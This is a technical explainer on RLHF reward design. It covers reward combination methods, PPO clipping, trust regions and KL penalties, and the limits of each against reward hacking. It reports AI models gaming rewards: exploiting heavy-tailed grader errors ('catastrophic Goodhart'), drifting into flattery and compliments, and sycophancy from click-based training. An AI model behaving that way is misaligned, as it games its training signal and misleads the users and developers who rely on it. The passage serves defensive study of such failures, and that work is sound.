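Even with equal influence, an average lets a high score on one reward compensate for failure on another. If a response has normalised scores of 2 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, its average is 0, the same as for a response that scores 0 on both. RVPO, the method that Montero and colleagues developed at Apple, replaces the average with a soft minimum:

A = −(1/k) × ln(the average over rewards of e^(−k × normalised score))

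As k increases, the result moves from nearly the average score to nearly the lowest. With k at 1, the lopsided response gets −1.33 and the balanced one still gets 0. The result can never exceed the lowest score by more than ln(number of rewards)/k, so with k at 1 the lopsided response's advantage would stay below −1.31 however helpful the response became.

That limit loosens as rewards are added. With 17 rewards, the result can exceed the lowest score by up to 5.7 when k is 0.5 and by up to 1.4 when k is 2. The researchers raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training, so the protection was weak at first and grew stronger.

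They trained Qwen models on 20,000 medical prompts, each with 5 to 17 criteria that GPT-4o mini marked as met or not. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions where a perfect score is 1. The table gives averages over five training runs, with the best checkpoint first and the final one second.

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
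| GRPO, one overall score from the judge | 0.167, 0.072 | 0.196, 0.160 | 0.242, 0.143 |
| GRPO, weighted sum of criteria | 0.179, 0.064 | 0.213, 0.035 | 0.232, 0.039 |
| GDPO | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.207, 0.042 |
| Hard minimum | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.243, 0.157 |
| RVPO | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.254, 0.217 |

RVPO's main benefit was that models lost less of their progress late in training. Its best checkpoints tied with the hard minimum's at three billion parameters and were slightly ahead of the other methods in the table at the two larger sizes. At seven billion parameters, asking the judge for one overall score did about as well as RVPO, so building 17 separate rewards may add little at that size.

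The final score also depends heavily on k. In single runs at seven billion parameters, raising k from 0.5 to 2 gave a final score of 0.204, but raising it from 1 to 2 gave zero. The researchers chose the schedule using HealthBench results at that size and then kept it for the 3 and 14 billion parameter models, so the results for those two are the fairer test.

### The cost of protecting the lowest score

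A low score may be due to a bad response or a faulty grader. Suppose three graders give one response normalised scores of 1.5, 1.5 and −2, and another response −0.5, −0.5 and 0. The first response has the higher average, 0.33 against −0.33, but with k at 1 the second has the higher soft minimum, −0.36 against −0.96. The soft minimum gives the right ranking if the third grader is a safety check that has caught something dangerous, while the average does if that grader is faulty. The scores are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish them.

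A hard minimum therefore gives a faulty grader almost a veto. In the noise test mentioned earlier, Montero and colleagues made one criterion's marks completely random. That criterion received 2.10 times an equal share of the weight under a hard minimum and 1.19 times under RVPO. When they instead turned a quarter of its passes into failures, to imitate a harsh judge, the figures were 1.17 and 1.06.

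Neither kind of corruption detectably changed the models' HealthBench scores. This is reassuring for cases where one criterion among many is bad and its errors are random, at least in the three-billion-parameter models tested. The result is less reassuring for a grader that consistently favours one kind of response, because its errors push the model in the same direction every time.

The same experiments show that priority weights should be applied after normalisation. Multiplying a pass-or-fail score by 0.3 before normalisation has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Multiplying by 0.2 afterwards cut the criterion's share to 0.83 of an equal share under RVPO and 0.30 under a hard minimum. In a single run, GDPO finished at 0.213 with weights applied after normalisation, compared with 0.026 without weights. That was slightly above RVPO's 0.204 in the same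 set of runs, so applying weights after normalisation may remove some of the apparent need for a soft minimum.

### Rewards that level off

Another approach reduces the payoff for raising a score that is already high. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a reference score for each prompt that represents a good enough response, and replace the reward r with

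log σ(r − reference score)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − reference score) is the probability that a person prefers the response to the reference. Suppose that probability is 99% for one response and 99.9% for another, so both are excellent. With β at 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01.

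The transformation also favours balanced responses. A response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness has the same total raw reward as one that beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% of the time on harmlessness. After the transformation, the total is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, which equals the logarithm of their product. The product is 1.8 times as large for the balanced response (0.9 × 0.9 versus 0.45 × 0.99), so training now favours it. If judgements of the two qualities are independent, the product is the probability that a response is good in both respects.

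Wang and colleagues tested this on a small PaLM 2 model with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The transformed rewards gave better results than a weighted sum of raw ones, especially when the model had moved far from its starting point. The transformed rewards also reduced shortcuts such as formatting everything as a list or telling users to consult a professional. The reference scores replace the weights. Lowering the reference score for one reward makes that reward level off sooner, and training then concentrates on the others.

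The logarithm levels off only for high scores. A grader that scores a response 10 points below the reference still subtracts about 10 from the total, so a faulty grader can block good responses. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use σ(r − reference score) itself, which always lies between 0 and 1. They call this preference as reward, or PAR. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of the SFT model, adjusting for length.

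| Reward used in training | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid, as in Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Score from a reward model that averages the parameters of five | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The KL penalty in this experiment was very weak, so it did little to keep the raw score from failing. Clipping limits the reward too, but it did no better than the raw score, possibly because the running mean rises along with the scores and raises the limits. Fu and colleagues say that PAR does little to improve a model's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

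The PAR experiments used only one reward. If a developer added two PAR rewards together, a response with probabilities of 1% for safety and 99% for helpfulness would score 1, the same as a response with 50% for each. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead would score the first response far lower. Bounding a reward at both ends therefore limits the damage a faulty grader can do, but it also limits how heavily a working grader can penalize a dangerous response.

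PAR helped less under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's lack of a critic, the network in PPO that predicts rewards and becomes unstable when they are large. GRPO's normalisation may also be partly responsible, because it undoes PAR's levelling off. If four responses have PAR scores between 0.990 and 0.999, dividing by their standard deviation enlarges those tiny differences to the same scale as any other group's. GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, would have the same effect, so it combines poorly with saturating transforms unless the developer uses a fixed scale.

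### Stopping at a target

A reward can also be useful only up to a point, which Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Beyond it, a higher reward goes with worse results. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards, one for similarity to a reference reply and one for matching its intent, such as informing or asking. As either reward increased, text quality, judged by other measures, first improved and then declined.

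The best point on a surface fitted to the results for both rewards together differed from the two separate proxy points. A target that suits one reward alone can therefore be wrong once the developer adds a second reward correlated with the first.

Their method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while making each reward reach its target. It does this by learning the weights during training:

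new weight = old weight + step size × (target − current average reward)

Suppose the target is 0.6 and the step size is 1. If the average reward is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.1, and if it is 0.7, the weight falls by 0.1. In one version, the weight stops falling at zero. Training then no longer optimizes for the reward, but the reward may keep rising because other rewards push it up. In the other version, the weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down to its target, so only this version limits how far a signal such as thumbs-up clicks can rise.

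Moskovitz and colleagues report better evaluation scores with constraints, but they tested only a small model on one dataset. The weights can also respond too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reproduced the method and found that the function keeping the weights between −1 and 1 left them high for too long after a reward had reached its target, so the researchers switched to simple clipping. Finding the proxy point is the harder problem, because it requires a trustworthy measure of quality. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it trained GPT-4o on clicks, so it could not have located the point at which clicks began to reward flattery.

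Other constrained methods set minimum standards. Safe RLHF, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a threshold. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) instead maximises safety while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness. On a public safety dataset, its method cut the shortfall in helpfulness from 0.239 to almost zero and improved the safety score. Developers can also constrain only some rewards. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps fixed weights for preferences and learns weights only for requirements.

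Constraints on harm give only limited guarantees. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that with learned weights, theory guarantees the limit only for an average over the policies that training passes through, which nobody can deploy. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected harm exceeds the limit, but that limit still applies to an average over prompts. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot gave harmful encouragement to about 2% of users. If each such answer counted as 1 and every other as 0, the average would be 0.02, within a limit of 0.05.

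### Several reward models for one objective

A developer who worries that one reward model has made mistakes can train several for the same objective and combine their scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a model with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when used to choose the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time.

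Training against an ensemble of five reward models worked better than training against one, and ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than those that differed only in fine-tuning. The mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation all did better than the minimum. The median and the minimum also require the models' scores to be comparable. Bradley-Terry fixes only the differences between scores, so one model might add 10 to the score of every response for a prompt, and the minimum would then exclude that model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training the scores for each pair of responses to add up to roughly zero.

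Ensembles did not remove errors that all the members shared. Models trained for helpfulness overused formulaic formats, and summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that averaging cancels independent errors but leaves shared ones. If each model's errors have a variance of 1, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.2 when the errors are independent, but only to 0.6 when they have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of extra models can bring the variance below 0.5.

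Reward models that learn from the same poisoned or skewed feedback will probably have the same faults. A developer could train each of five models on a different vendor's data and use the median of their scores, which a single faulty model can move no further than the next score above or below. Each model would then have only a fifth of the data to learn from. Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the random seeds between models, so they didn't test this approach.

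### Choosing a method

1. **Measure influence before training.** Sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, and calculate every reward's correlation with the advantage, overall and by subject. If the correlations already match the intended priorities, a plain weighted sum may be enough. Repeat the measurement during training, because the correlations change as the model learns.
2. **Fix the scales.** Merge near-duplicate rewards, normalise the rest separately and apply the priority weights afterwards. Set a minimum for the divisor so that noise stays small. With a minimum of 0.1, a difference of 0.05 becomes 0.5 rather than 1.41. MO-GRPO's published code adds only 0.0001 to the divisor, which prevents division by zero but does almost nothing about noise.
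3. **Separate requirements from preferences.** If a reliable check exists for a requirement, such as whether the answer is correct, make the easier rewards conditional on passing it. If the requirement concerns an average, such as the overall rate of harmful answers, use a constraint and check small groups of users separately.
4. **Use a soft minimum only with graders that people have audited.** Start with a low k, and compare the lowest-scoring responses with human judgements. If people often disagree with a grader, lower its weight after normalisation or remove it.
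5. **Give popularity signals a ceiling.** For clicks, hearts and similar rewards, use a saturating transform or a target that can push the reward back down. With a saturating transform, use a fixed scale in place of group normalisation.
6. **Break a grader on purpose.** Replace one reward with random scores in a short training run, and in a second run with scores that consistently favour something easy to count, such as exclamation marks. The first run shows how much noise the combination amplifies. The second shows how far one biased grader can move the model, which the random-noise tests of RVPO did not measure.

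## Limiting each update with clipping and trust regions

A single update can go too far even when the developer has combined the rewards carefully. Reinforcement learning computes each update from responses the model has already generated, and these become a less reliable guide as the model moves away from the policy that generated them. Developers often take several gradient steps on one batch to save compute, so the later steps use responses from an outdated policy. A trust region limits how far the model can move before it generates new responses.

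### The trust region

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, gave this idea a mathematical basis. Their method, TRPO, starts from a proof that

actual reward of the new policy ≥ estimated reward − C × largest KL divergence

The estimate comes from the old policy's responses. The KL divergence compares the old and new policies in the situation where they differ most, and the constant C is larger when the advantages are larger. An update that raises the right-hand side above the old policy's reward must improve the actual reward.

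In practice, C is so large that using it would make the steps tiny, so TRPO instead maximises the estimated reward while keeping the average KL divergence of each update below a fixed limit.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version of the bound for language models. Its penalty is

2 × largest reward × T(T − 1) × D²

where T is the number of tokens in a response and D is the largest amount of probability that the update shifts between tokens at any one position. With 1,000 tokens, rewards between −1 and 1, and a D of only 0.001, the penalty is about 2, which is the entire range of the reward. The theory therefore explains why small steps are safer, but it doesn't guarantee that steps of a practical size are safe.

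The bound also applies whatever reward the developer has chosen. If that reward favours flattery, a trust region helps training increase flattery more reliably.

### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO's calculations are too expensive for large models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced its constraint with a simpler objective, which GRPO later inherited. For each token, PPO maximises

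min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

As before, ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and A is the advantage. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. A typical ε is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2. This ε is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.

Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 and its ratio has risen to 1.5. The first term is 1.5 and the second is 1.2, so the objective is 1.2. Raising the ratio further wouldn't change the objective, so the token's gradient is zero. If the advantage is −1 instead, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, so training still pushes the token's probability down. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction.

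| Advantage | ρ below 0.8 | ρ from 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Pushes up | Pushes up | No push |
| Negative | No push | Pushes down | Pushes down |

Schulman and colleagues tested different update limits on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because the trained policy did far worse than random on one task. Clipping worked best with ε at 0.2, averaging 0.82, compared with 0.76 at the tighter limit of 0.1 and 0.70 at the looser limit of 0.3.

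### Why tokens still leave the range

Clipping removes a token's own contribution to the gradient once its probability ratio has moved far enough in the rewarded direction, but the token's probability can still change. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that every ratio starts at 1, so the first step on a batch is the same with or without clipping. A large first step can move the policy well outside the clipping range before clipping has any effect. A developer who takes only one step per batch therefore gets almost no protection from it.

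Later steps can also move a clipped token further, because all tokens share the same parameters. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) prove that this happens when the batch's total gradient points in the same direction as the clipped token's own gradient would without clipping. That condition held for 25% to 45% of the samples they checked, depending on the task. With an upper limit of 1.2, ratios exceeded 4 on almost all of their tasks. Examples that push in the same direction are especially likely to cause this extra movement, so clipping may be least effective against coherent feedback, which can already dominate an average gradient.

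The ratio measures only the change in the sampled token's probability, so it can stay within the clipping range while the probabilities of other tokens change a lot. Suppose the sampled token stays at a probability of 0.5 while another token falls from 0.25 to almost zero. The ratio is still 1, but the KL divergence that TRPO limits grows without bound as the other token's probability approaches zero.

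In Engstrom and colleagues' robotics runs, the largest ratios consistently exceeded PPO's limit, though the average KL divergence stayed below the bound used for TRPO. Details such as reward scaling and the learning-rate schedule affected how the KL divergence changed during training and explained most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. PPO's ε therefore doesn't cap the size of an update, and measuring the KL divergence after each update is a better way to tell how far the policy moved.

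### A large ratio can be a small change

The ratio is an even poorer measure for language models, because they choose from a huge number of tokens and most are very unlikely. In an example from Qi and colleagues, one token rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100. Clipping cuts off its gradient, although less than 0.01 of probability has moved. Another token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81. That is just inside the clipping range, so training can keep pushing the token down even though 0.19 of probability has moved.

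Their replacement, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), blocks an update if it would move a token's probability further from its old value and the policy has already moved too far at that position. Measuring the movement over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version measures only the change in the sampled token's probability. This worked about as well as tracking the 20 most likely tokens. With a threshold of 0.15, the simplest version would block the second change in the example and allow the first.

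To test stability, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so a stable method should eventually get all of them right. DPPO came close, while methods without a trust region collapsed. The collapse seemed to come from at most 0.5% of updates, each of which cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a response with a negative advantage. Blocking only those updates prevented the collapse.

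The software that generates responses and the software that trains on them can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. Training with DPPO stayed stable when the trust region limited movement from the probabilities used to generate the responses, but collapsed when it limited movement from probabilities recalculated by the training software.

DPPO also raised scores faster than GRPO, and to a higher final level, when a reward model supplied the rewards for two open-ended chat datasets. This is an improvement if the reward model is accurate, but a more efficient method may exploit any flaw in the reward model sooner.

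### What the variants loosen and tighten

Several other methods change the limit for rare tokens, because clipping can stop a model from learning useful but unusual reasoning steps. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, keeps the lower limit at 0.8 and raises the upper one to 1.28. CISPO weights the gradient by a capped ratio but never switches the gradient off. CISPO was one of the methods that collapsed in Qi and colleagues' stability test.

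Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BandPO* that no fixed ratio range suits both rare and common tokens. With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.08 can rise by only 0.016 before clipping takes effect. Allowing it to rise by 0.4 would require an ε of 5, which would not limit increases for a token at 0.8, since its probability can rise by at most 0.2. BandPO sets one limit on KL divergence and uses it to calculate a separate ratio range for each token. It did better than both ordinary clipping and DAPO's raised limit on maths tests with three models of three to eight billion parameters.

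The table shows the probability at which each method would stop pushing a token. The BandPO row assumes a KL limit of 0.1.

| Method | Rising from 0.0001 | Rising from 0.08 | Falling from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.00012 | 0.096 | 0.79 |
| DAPO | 0.00013 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| DPPO, threshold 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| BandPO | 0.096 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| CISPO | No limit | No limit | No limit |

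DPPO and BandPO limit common tokens more tightly than PPO does, and rare tokens much more loosely. That suits mathematical reasoning, but it also leaves more room for a new quirk, which starts out as a rare token. Under PPO's limit, a word with probability 0.0001 needs at least 26 updates to reach 0.01. DPPO's limit would allow that increase in one update, although the learning rate would normally keep the step far smaller.

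All of these methods either let a token's gradient through or leave nothing to pull the token back. In June 2026, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, proposed a gradual limit, DRPO, which adapts the smooth penalty of *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024). When an update would move a token further from its old probability, DRPO multiplies the token's gradient by

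1 − (change in probability so far / threshold)

With a threshold of 0.15, a token that has moved by 0.05 keeps two thirds of its gradient. At 0.15 the gradient is zero, and at 0.19 it reverses with about a quarter of its original strength, which pulls the token back.

DRPO matched or beat the best competing method in all six main maths experiments. Training without a trust region sometimes did well, but performance dropped in three experiments, in one case from 25% accuracy to 17%. It is unclear how strong DRPO's limit was in these runs. The paper gives its threshold as 12.5, but if that is the threshold in the formula, no token could reach it, because a probability can't change by more than 1.

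### Steady pressure in one direction

These methods were designed to keep training stable, but they also help when bad feedback is brief. If a grader breaks and rewards nonsense for a single batch, taking several steps on that batch without a limit could badly damage the model. Clipping usually reduces the damage, and later batches with a working grader can repair it.

Clipping doesn't limit the total change that a grader can cause by being slightly wrong in every batch. After each round of updates, PPO makes the new policy the starting point for the next round, so the trust region moves with the model. If each update raised a token's probability by the full 20%, the probability would go from 0.01 to 0.06 in 10 updates and to 0.95 in 25. Halving ε to 0.1 would only delay reaching 0.95 to 48 updates. The token could get there in 19 updates under DAPO's upper limit, and in 7 under DPPO's threshold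 of 0.15.

Small updates can add up to a large change without ever triggering clipping. A token whose probability rises by 1% of its current value per update goes from 0.01 to 0.95 in 458 updates. Clipping limits the change within each round, regardless of how much earlier rounds changed the probability. If one reward pushes a token's probability up by 30% once and another pushes a different token's up by 1% every round, clipping restrains only the first.

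Under the same limit on each update, a policy can move much further in total if the updates point in the same direction, because for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. For example, one hundred updates with a KL divergence of 0.00001 each would leave the policy at a KL divergence of about 0.001 from its starting point if their directions were unrelated, but about 0.1 if they all pointed the same way.

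The clipping limit applies to each token separately, but a value such as deference is expressed in whole sentences. If an update makes each token in a 20-token sentence 20% more likely, every token stays within the clipping range, but the sentence becomes about 38 times more likely.

Clipping also treats all sources of feedback alike, because it acts after training has combined the rewards. A developer could set a narrower clipping range for prompts scored by a less trusted grader. Shrinking the advantages on those prompts would be more direct, because it also weakens the first step on each batch, which clipping does not affect.

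### Clipping against corrupted rewards

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports the closest test. Zhu and Kang trained a maths model with seven billion parameters on problems where half of the reference answers were wrong, comparing GRPO with five variants, including DAPO and the adaptive-clipping method SAPO. None of the variants was consistently better than plain GRPO, and all were 3.1 to 7.3 points less accurate than GRPO trained on correct answers.

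Most of the wrong answers in this kind of data are easy for the model to learn because an earlier copy of the same model produced them. When every reference answer was wrong, the model earned rewards 149% higher on average than it did with correct answers. It was rewarded for mistakes it already tended to make, and clipping does little to prevent that. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002, so the limit allows larger increases for tokens the model already favors.

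In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without clipping when a coin flip decided each reward. In one maths model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they report that it usually affects less than 1% in GRPO training. Even so, the model's choices became steadily more predictable with clipping and more varied without it. A limit on updates can therefore change a model's behaviour even when the rewards contain no information.

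The same experiments show what clipping is good for. Without it, an eight-billion-parameter model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on a maths test within 100 steps. Around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy fell sharply. (Chen and colleagues attribute such gains from random rewards to models that were already right most of the time.)

Random errors are a poor stand-in for a biased source, though, because they have no consistent direction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that, in a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, they simply shrink the useful gradient by a factor of

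1 − share of bad responses marked good − share of good responses marked bad

If both shares are 20%, the model still learns in the right direction, at 60% of the strength. Random changes in the size of the advantages matter even less. *Clipping Bottleneck* (2026) tested this by multiplying the advantages by random numbers between 0.8 and 1.2, and found that DAPO's best performance hardly changed.

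No published experiment seems to have compared different clipping strengths under a reward that steadily favours one unwanted behaviour. A fairly simple test would be to add a small bonus for opening with a compliment, then train three copies of a model with ε at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.28, using the same learning rate and no penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. The arithmetic above suggests that all three models would eventually learn to give the compliments, and that a smaller ε would at most delay this.

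## Limiting the total distance from the starting model

Clipping discourages large changes from a recent version of the model, but a small push that recurs in every update can still move the model a long way. A KL penalty discourages distance from a reference model that stays fixed for the whole run, so the resulting limit doesn't depend on how long training lasts. If the reward is bounded, a developer can calculate this limit in advance.

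### How far one reward can move the model

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Written out, this is the average of r − β log(π/π₀) over the policy's responses. Let Z be the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and define

π* = π₀ × e^(r/β) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

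β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

When two responses, a and b, are compared under π*, Z cancels:

log-odds of a over b = log-odds under the reference model + (r(a) − r(b)) / β

If r is a weighted sum of several rewards, each reward adds its own term to the log-odds. A reward with weight w and scores between 0 and 1 can therefore shift the log-odds by at most w/β, which multiplies the odds by at most e^(w/β).

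| β | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 20 | 22,000 |
| 0.04 | 12 | 1,800 | 72 billion |

Suppose the reference model opens one answer in 10,000 with a compliment, and a reward with weight 1 favours compliments as strongly as it can. With β at 1, the rate can rise to about 3 in 10,000. With β at 0.1, it can reach 69%. Common values of β therefore do very little to limit a reward with a large weight. With β at 0.1, a developer would have to keep a reward's weight below 0.07 to stop it from more than doubling the odds of any behaviour.

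The cap applies to each signal separately, but the effects of signals that push in the same direction add up. Three rewards that each have a weight of 0.1 and all give higher scores to flattery can together push the model as hard as one with a weight of 0.3.

The cap also holds only at the optimum, which real training may never reach, and only for bounded rewards on a fixed scale. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. If the total reward for a prompt has a standard deviation of only 0.1, a β of 0.04 acts like 0.004, and the cap has almost no effect.

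### When more reward makes the model worse

Setting the cap requires knowing how much movement is too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored the outputs.

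The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the score from the smaller model kept rising. With reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b × log d), where d = √KL

For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to its starting value at about 150. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality held up at larger KL divergences. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance.

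Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same, so the penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare training methods. Picking the best of several responses achieved a similar gain to reinforcement learning with much less KL divergence. A well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence, so a low KL divergence doesn't prove that a model's values are intact.

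Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. As KL divergence grew, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones rose and then fell. With a small β, models often performed best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. Performance declined less with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever larger one.

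However, the smaller the KL budget, the more closely a model's learned preferences tracked response length. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model kept close to its starting point relies on simple features. A strict penalty could therefore favour whatever is easiest to learn from the feedback, which might be a superficial quirk.

The right budget also depends on how much feedback there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

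√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. Ten times as many comparisons justify adding about 2.3 to the budget, not multiplying it by ten.

In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak scores closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward models. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and didn't train a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested in real training.

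### Huge rewards at almost no KL cost

All of this assumes that a large reward requires a large KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption can fail. They treat the reward as the sum of a response's true usefulness and an error. Whether the assumption fails depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

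Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one response in a billion, and average 1,500. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference model, gains 15 points of reward. Its KL divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.15

Errors above a million are a billion times rarer. If one in every 100,000 responses has an error this large, the policy also gains 15 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. With even larger and rarer errors, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily low KL divergence. Nearly all of its responses are unchanged, so on average they are no more useful than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

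Raising β doesn't help when the reward is heavy-tailed, because Z, the average of e^(r/β), is then infinite for every β. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum, and the w/β cap doesn't apply.

The penalty works when the errors have light tails. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 9.9 instead of 0.15. For a reward that follows a bell curve, the proof from Aouad and colleagues implies that a KL divergence of K can raise the average reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations, so a budget of 2 allows a rise of up to two standard deviations and a budget of 8 allows up to four.

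Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty can make the model as useful as anyone wants, provided that usefulness has no upper limit, usefulness and error are both light-tailed, and the two are independent. Independence is hard to achieve. In one of their examples, usefulness follows a bell curve and the errors average zero at every level of usefulness, but only middling responses have any error. Selecting the highest rewards then mostly selects middling responses whose errors raised their rewards. Even if the reward models used by Gao and colleagues had light tails, this kind of dependence may explain why quality fell.

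To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens.

They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, which is very little for a KL divergence of 13. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

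Even with a heavy tail, training may not find the extreme responses, because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes, and a one-in-a-billion response might never appear. The danger is greater when the model can fairly easily trigger a fault in the grader, such as a scoring bug that occasionally returns an enormous number.

### Bounded rewards and stronger penalties

The simplest remedy is to bound the reward for each response, as saturating transforms do. Bounding only the average reward isn't enough, because the policy can still reach the same average through a few extreme responses. GRPO's normalisation also limits the effect of outliers. In a group of 64 responses, no advantage can exceed about 7.9, however large the highest reward is.

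Bounding rewards has a drawback when extreme rewards reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its developer clipped the rewards.

Another remedy is a penalty that responds more strongly to rare responses becoming more likely. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π₀, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. In the example above, the policy made one-in-a-billion responses ten million times more likely. The KL divergence was only 0.15 because the logarithm of ten million is about 16, whereas the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

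Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built this into DPO by replacing log(π/π₀) in the loss with

π/π₀ + log(π/π₀)

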